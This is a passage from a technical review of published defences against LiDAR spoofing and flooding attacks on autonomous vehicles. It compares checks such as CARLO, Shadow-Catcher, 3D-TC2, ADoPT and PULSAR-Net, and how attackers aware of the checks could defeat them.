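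| Relayed copies of the sensor's own pulses | Misses them | Same |
| Mirrors, dark surfaces and shaped objects | Misses them, because any echo is genuine | Same |
| A few points changed, in the sensor or on the network | Misses the change | Usually misses it |
| Old or wholly invented scans | Misses them | Should detect them after a delay, if the car is moving |

A car could also try to apply the nudges to individual objects. When it drifts 5 cm to the left, a real parked car should appear 5 cm farther to the right in the next scan, while a phantom that the attacker holds at a fixed distance and direction from the sensor would not move. Porter and colleagues didn't test this. At 40 m, neighbouring points are about 13 cm apart, so the software would have to locate each object more precisely than the spacing of its points, or average over many scans as the car drives.

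## Checking the data against physics, time and other sensors

A consistency check tests whether LiDAR data agree with physics, with earlier scans or with other sensors, so it can expose false points wherever an attacker added them, even inside the LiDAR. But a false scene that could have been real will pass. The check needs no secret, whereas a data watermark, a pulse fingerprint and a message authentication code all depend on something an attacker can't predict.

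### Beams that pass through a car

CARLO, a check developed by Sun and colleagues, relies on the fact that a laser beam can reach a point only if nothing solid is in the way. A real car stops most of the beams that hit it, but a false car made of 60 points is full of gaps, and the beams that pass through them hit the road behind.

CARLO applies two tests to each box that the object detector reports. One divides the box into cells 25 cm wide and calculates the share that beams have shown to be empty:

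$$f = \frac{N_{\text{empty cells}}}{N_{\text{all cells}}}$$

Sun and colleagues found no overlap between the values of $f$ for real cars in KITTI and those for 600 simulated false cars, even when they allowed for errors in the detector's boxes. But this test takes about 100 milliseconds per car, about the same as the time between two scans.

The other test takes 5 milliseconds. It looks at the frustum that runs from the sensor through the box and beyond, and calculates the share of its points that lie behind the box:

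$$g = \frac{N_{\text{behind}}}{N_{\text{in front}} + N_{\text{inside}} + N_{\text{behind}}}$$

If a frustum contains 80 points, with 70 on a car and 10 behind it, $g$ is 12.5%. If 10 are on the supposed car and 70 are on the road behind it, $g$ is 87.5%, and the car is probably fake. Points on the road near the box make the results less clear, so CARLO uses $g$ only for clear cases and sends the rest to the slower test. The average time of 8.5 milliseconds per car implies that about one box in 30 needs the slower test.

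With false cars 5 to 8 m ahead, CARLO cut the attack's average success rate from around 80% to 5.5%. At least 99.5% of the objects it rejected really were false, and the rest were real vehicles at least 40 m away, which Sun and colleagues consider harmless. That percentage depends on how common false cars are, though. If each test scan contained one, CARLO wrongly rejected a real vehicle about once in 200 scans, or every 20 seconds of driving. On an ordinary road, almost all its rejections would be mistakes of this kind or corrections of the detector's own errors. (It rejected a flower bed that the detector had taken for a car.)

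Sun and colleagues' second defence, SVF, builds the same information into the detector. It arranges the points from the sensor's viewpoint, so that a car and the object hiding it appear side by side. A neural network then estimates how likely each point is to belong to a vehicle, and the 3D detector uses these estimates along with the points. SVF reduced the attack's average success rate to 2.3%. However, it requires retraining the detector, and it lowered average precision on moderately difficult cars by two to three percentage points.

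CARLO works less well at long range. When Hallyburton and colleagues put false cars 30 m away, the attack worked nearly as often with CARLO as without it. A frustum is narrow at that distance and contains few points, so a false car looks more like a real one. So if a phantom starts far away and approaches, the car's software could have an established track for it before it is close enough for CARLO to reject.

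### Missing shadows

A solid object also leaves an empty region behind it, where no beam can reach the road. Hau, Demetriou and colleagues (2020), in *Shadow-Catcher*, used these shadows to verify objects. The length of the shadow follows from similar triangles:

$$l = d\,\frac{h}{H-h}$$

$H$ is the height of the sensor, $h$ the height of the object, and $d$ the distance to the object's far side. With a sensor 1.73 m above the road, a 1 m tall object whose far side is 8 m away casts a shadow 11 m long. An object as tall as the sensor casts a shadow that extends to the end of the sensor's range.

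Each false point usually replaces the true point behind it, so a false object casts a shadow, as a real one does. But beams without a false point still reach the road, so the shadow contains many points that a real object would have blocked.

Hau and colleagues labelled shadows by hand in 120 KITTI scans and found one for 597 of 607 objects. Real shadows aren't perfectly empty, because a branch may hang over them or a taller object may stand behind. Shadow-Catcher therefore examines only the lowest 20 cm above the road, and gives each point in the shadow a weight:

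$$w = 0.5^{(s+m)/\alpha}$$

Here $s$ runs from 0 just behind the object to 1 at the shadow's far end, $m$ runs from 0 on the shadow's centre line to 1 at its edge, and $\alpha$ sets how fast the weight falls. The score is the average weight, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and a score above 0.2 marks the shadow as abnormal.

Because the score is an average, one false point in the wrong place can make a real pedestrian look fake. To prevent this, a second step groups the points in an abnormal shadow into clusters. The shadow of a false object usually contains several dense clusters of road points, whereas a real shadow with a few planted points doesn't. A classifier told the two apart with about 96% accuracy.

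The researchers tested the method on 600 KITTI scans, each with a false car, pedestrian or cyclist 5 to 8 m ahead. The first step flagged 94% of the false objects and 6.9% of the real ones. With about five objects per scan, it would wrongly flag a real one about once every three scans, so the second step would have to clear nearly all of these real objects.

Hallyburton and colleagues got weaker results when they rebuilt Shadow-Catcher. They object that its developers tuned it on the test data and gave it KITTI's hand-labelled boxes instead of a detector's less accurate ones. These are good objections, since a car on the road has no hand-labelled boxes.

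Hau and colleagues put the method's useful range at 10 m. KITTI's scanner recorded about 860 points on a 2 by 2 m patch of road 5 to 10 m away, but only about 100 at 20 to 25 m. An attacker who can inject 200 points could replace all of those and produce a convincing shadow. The 10 m limit was based on 2020 equipment. Researchers have since injected thousands of points on sensors that fire at regular intervals, so the check may no longer be safe on those sensors even at close range.

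Shadows can also reveal objects that an attacker has hidden, because an object the detector misses still blocks the LiDAR's beams. Hau and Demetriou (2022), in *Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, search for empty regions that no detected object explains, then trace them back to their cause. The approach should suit attacks that confuse the detector, but many random points could fill the shadow.

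### Objects without a past

Real cars don't suddenly appear a few metres ahead. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (You, Hau and Demetriou, 2021) uses this fact in a check called 3D-TC2. A neural network takes the last 20 scans and predicts a map of the current scene from above, labelling each small cell as vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian, other object or background. The check then lays the detector's boxes over the map and raises an alarm if the network predicted background for most of the cells under a detected car.

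It detected over 98% of false cars but only about half of false pedestrians. You et al. attribute this to the prediction network, which classifies small objects poorly. That explains false alarms better than missed detections, because a false pedestrian, like a false car, is absent from earlier frames, so the network should predict background in the cells it occupies.

*ADoPT* (Cho, Cao and colleagues, 2023) does not use the object detector. It estimates how every point moved between scans, shifts the points from the last ten scans to their estimated current positions, and merges them with the new scan. It then groups the merged points into clusters and removes every cluster that contains an old point. The remaining clusters contain only points from the new scan, and if enough remains, the method raises an alarm.

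The false points can themselves spoil the estimate of motion by pulling old points towards them. ADoPT therefore looks for the motion that minimises

$$L = L_{\text{distance}} + 2\,L_{\text{coherence}}$$

The first term measures the distance from each moved point to its nearest neighbour in the new scan, and from each point in the new scan to its nearest moved point. The second grows when points in the same cluster move differently, which stops a few false points from pulling part of a real car away from the rest.

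Cho and colleagues compared the checks on nuScenes scans. Each attacked scan had a false object of up to 200 points.

| Check | Untouched scans flagged | False cars detected | False cyclists detected | False pedestrians detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLO | 47.2% | 48.0% | 49.4% | 48.0% |
| 3D-TC2 with PointPillars | 20.7% | 98.6% | 95.0% | 56.9% |
| 3D-TC2 with SECOND | 19.6% | 98.3% | 45.8% | 47.5% |
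| ADoPT | 4.5% | 97.2% | 98.3% | 95.2% |

CARLO did no better than chance on nuScenes, although it had removed most false cars from KITTI scans. Cho and colleagues attribute this to bounding boxes that fit objects badly. Another likely cause is that nuScenes used a 32-beam scanner and KITTI a 64-beam one, so thresholds set for one don't suit the other. A carmaker would at least have to recalibrate CARLO for each sensor.

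The 95% for false cyclists in the second row is also less impressive than it looks, because the majority rule would have flagged most real cyclists too. In You and colleagues' tests on untouched scans, the prediction network marked only 1% to 10% of the cells under real cyclists as bicycles.

ADoPT looks clearly better than the others, but if it checked ten scans a second, even a false alarm rate of 4.5% would mean 27 false alarms a minute. It can't yet run that fast, because each check takes 2.1 seconds, during which a car at 60 km/h travels 35 m. Cho and colleagues cut this to 0.7 seconds but lost some accuracy. They also used different settings for dense and sparse false objects, although in practice the kind of object wouldn't be known in advance. In the test on sparse false cars, ADoPT detected 85.4% of them and flagged 9.3% of untouched scans.

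Both checks were tested only on objects that appeared in a single scan. A false object that stays longer gradually becomes part of the record of earlier scans. Cho and colleagues argue that software could prevent this by deleting false points as soon as it detects them. This works as long as the first detection succeeds. If it fails, the software compares the next scan with a record that includes the false object.

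Most of ADoPT's misses were false objects that touched a real one. Cho et al. consider these fairly harmless, since the car has to avoid the real object anyway. According to You et al., 3D-TC2 would miss an obstacle that an attacker hides consistently from the moment the car approaches, because no change ever occurs.

### Which sensor is wrong?

A car can also check its LiDAR data against other sensors. A defence called LIFE compares the camera image with the point cloud before the object detector runs, both for individual points and for the whole scan. Hallyburton and colleagues accept that LIFE is suited to detecting false cars in an empty lane, but argue that it would miss false points lined up with a real car in the image, because the image and the point cloud would still match. Their argument is convincing, but their experiments tested only CARLO, SVF and Shadow-Catcher, not LIFE.

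When two sensors disagree, the car can tell that one of them is wrong, but not which one. Guesmi and Shafique write that the core assumption of sensor fusion is that at least one sensor will provide reliable information under most conditions. That helps only if the car can tell which sensor is reliable.

Software can keep a running estimate of how much to trust each sensor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one LiDAR in a thousand is under attack, and that the camera detects a pedestrian the LiDAR misses. A healthy LiDAR misses such a pedestrian 5% of the time and an attacked one 90% of the time, so each scan with this disagreement multiplies the odds of an attack by 18. The probability of an attack is 1.8% after one such scan, 24% after two and 85% after three.

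The calculation treats the scans as independent, which they rarely are, and assumes that the camera is right. If an attack on the camera were equally likely and caused the same disagreement equally often, more scans would not help tell the two attacks apart. Telling them apart requires evidence that would differ between them, such as a radar echo from the pedestrian. A majority vote among the three sensors then works unless an attacker deceives two of them.

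### Losing the car's position

The checks described so far protect object detection, but false points can also disrupt the software that works out the car's position by matching scans. A wall ahead fixes the car's position forwards and backwards, and a wall beside it fixes the position sideways. If most of the useful surfaces lie in one direction, an attacker who falsifies that part of the view can leave the software with few reliable surfaces to match.

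Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025), in *SLAMSpoof*, developed a score that measures this concentration at each place on a route, and suggested that operators use it to find dangerous sites. They tested three positioning programs in simulation. With one of them, KISS-ICP, a false wall caused an average error of 0.6 m in the least vulnerable places and 16.7 m in the most vulnerable.

They then attacked a small ground vehicle outdoors. The table gives the errors in its estimated position.

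| Attack | KISS-ICP | A-LOAM | hdl_localization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooding | 8.4 m | 6.1 m | 4.2 m |
| False wall | 4.8 m | 4.1 m | 2.8 m |

The paper's main figure, an error of at least 4.2 m for all three programs, holds only for flooding. Even the smallest error is large. Nagata and colleagues cite earlier work in which 0.29 m was enough for a car to touch the lane line on a local road. But the test favoured the attacker, because the researchers limited the LiDAR's range to 50 m, which removed distant surfaces that might have helped, and the vehicle relied on LiDAR alone.

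They recommended adding an inertial measurement unit, which senses acceleration and rotation and which a laser can't affect. In 2026, Nagata and colleagues showed that adding one isn't enough. Their newer attack, D-SLAMSpoof, moves the false points from scan to scan. In simulation, it caused an error of at least 3 m in 87.2% of attempts, against 22.8% for a fixed false wall. In an indoor test with a real VLP-16, it succeeded nearly every time against all three programs they tried, two of which already combined LiDAR with inertial data. (The 100 runs per program differed only in their random starting values, so they are repeated analyses of the same recordings.)

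A program that blends the two sources lets false LiDAR data pull the combined estimate away. The defence that Nagata and colleagues propose, ISD-SLAM, keeps the sources apart and compares them:

$$D = w_1E_{\text{direction}} + w_2E_{\text{speed}}$$

$E_{\text{direction}}$ measures how much the direction of travel calculated from LiDAR differs from the direction calculated from the inertial sensors, and $E_{\text{speed}}$ does the same for speed. If the speed is 9 m/s according to the LiDAR positions and 14 m/s according to the wheels and inertial sensors, the speed error is 5 m/s. The weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ add up to 1.

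When $D$ exceeds a threshold, the software discards the LiDAR position and tracks the car from the last good position using only inertial sensors. After the attack ends, it restarts LiDAR positioning and joins the two parts of the path. In simulations on two courses, 96% of the alarms were correct, and the check caught 97% of the cases it should have flagged. It also prevented the large jumps in position that occurred without it.

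Nagata and colleagues tested the defence only in simulation, and they concede that choosing good weights for an unfamiliar route remains difficult. A car also can't rely on inertial sensors for long, because their errors accumulate. If its heading is wrong by 0.1°, the car is 0.29 m off course after 166 m, which takes 12 seconds at 50 km/h. That is enough time to slow down and stop.

### Seeing through a flood

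Detecting a false scan doesn't restore a pedestrian whom the attack has hidden, because the flooded point cloud no longer contains the information needed to do that. The sensor's original recording did contain it. For each firing, a LiDAR records the strength of the incoming light over the whole measurement window. It then keeps only the time of the peak and discards the rest of this recording, which is called the waveform.

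Software can detect a flood by analysing the frequencies in the waveform, because a flood is a rapid train of pulses. Suzuki and colleagues published a detector of this type in 2025. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* reports that it detects at least 90% of floods even when the car is at cruising speed, but gives no false alarm rate. The main drawback is that most commercial LiDARs don't let other software read the waveform, as Nagata and colleagues point out.

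*Neural Reconstruction* presents PULSAR-Net, a neural network that uses the waveform to recover the scene. It relies on the fact that many modern LiDARs fire several lasers at once. The attacker's beam is wider than the sensor, so all the receivers active at that moment record the same train of pulses. True echoes differ from receiver to receiver because each laser hits a different surface. The network labels every moment of the waveform as background, true echo or attack, then blanks out the attack and takes the highest remaining peak as the echo.

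PULSAR-Net was trained on simulated floods that varied in timing and strength, so that it wouldn't learn just one pattern. The table shows results on simulated nuScenes scans with the PointPillars detector. The detector's average precision on the untouched scans was 69.9.

| Lasers fired at once | Points restored to within 0.5 m | Detector's average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Any number, no defence | 3% | 0 |
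| 1 | 68% | 0.9 |
| 4 | 83% | 60.0 |
| 5 | 86% | 63.3 |
| 110 | 86% | 65.5 |

With a single laser, the network restored two thirds of the points, but the detector still found almost nothing. The remaining third presumably stayed scattered and disrupted the detector. The share of restored points is therefore a poor measure of success. Older sensors such as the VLP-16, which fires one laser at a time, would gain little from this defence.

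The developers then worked with a LiDAR supplier to build a sensor that outputs its waveform and reads 96 channels at once. They flooded it with real laser light in four static and three driving sequences of 100 scans each. Without the defence, detection failed almost completely. With PULSAR-Net, the detector CenterPoint recovered 91.7% of the hidden vehicles in the static sequences and 73.2% in the driving ones, at speeds of up to 30.5 km/h.

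There was no untouched version of the driving sequences, so it isn't clear how many of the missing 27% the detector would have missed anyway. In the static scenes, the detector did as well on restored scans as on untouched ones, which suggests the detector or the movement caused some of the loss. The developers acknowledge that the network might create objects that aren't there, and that they did not analyse this for driving. They recommend switching the network on only after a separate detector reports a flood, and using the recovered scene to slow down or reach a safe place.

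PULSAR-Net processes about 32 scans a second, fast enough for a car, but on a powerful desktop graphics card. It also relies on attackers being unable to send different pulses to different receivers. That assumption seems safe for now, because an attacker would need several very thin beams, each aimed at a different spot on a moving sensor.

### When the attacker knows the check

Most of these detection rates come from attacks that took no account of the check. Sun and colleagues did try to defeat their own defences, CARLO and SVF, but both attempts failed. Against CARLO, they searched for false cars that would give the detector a smaller box and so a smaller share of empty cells. Against SVF, they searched for points that would raise the network's estimates, but the average never reached 0.2, compared with 0.73 for real vehicles. The search was a fairly weak test because it could only move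 and reshape the false points as a whole, and Sun and colleagues expect that stronger attacks may appear.

A year later, Hallyburton and colleagues found a simpler weakness in CARLO that lets an attacker hide a real car, even though the check was meant to prevent injection. CARLO treats false points behind a real car as beams that have passed through it, so it rejects the car. With up to 200 points in no particular pattern, this worked on over 40% of cars 50 m away.

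Shadow-Catcher's developers added the second step to counter this kind of attack. They calculated that an attacker who knows the classifier would need at least 200 points to make a real object's shadow pass for a false one. That figure applies to shadows without clusters, which were 86% of the real ones. The others already look a little more like a false object's shadow, so fewer points may be enough.

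The frustum attack, in which false points line up with a real car, defeated all three checks that Hallyburton and colleagues tested against it. This is partly because the space behind a real car is already in shadow. A false car there needs no shadow of its own, and few road points lie behind it that would show it is false.

The checks that compare data over time have had much less scrutiny. You et al. assumed an attacker who knows 3D-TC2 completely, but their test attacks did not use that knowledge. Cho et al. did not test ADoPT against attacks that exploit knowledge of the defence, and Nagata et al. did not test ISD-SLAM against them either.

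Running several checks together makes an attack harder, but how much harder depends on how the car combines them. Suppose it runs four independent checks, each with a false alarm rate of 5%. If any one check can raise the alarm, an attacker has to pass all four, but 18.5% of untouched scans cause a false alarm. If all four have to agree, false alarms fall to about six in a million scans, but an attacker has to pass only one check.
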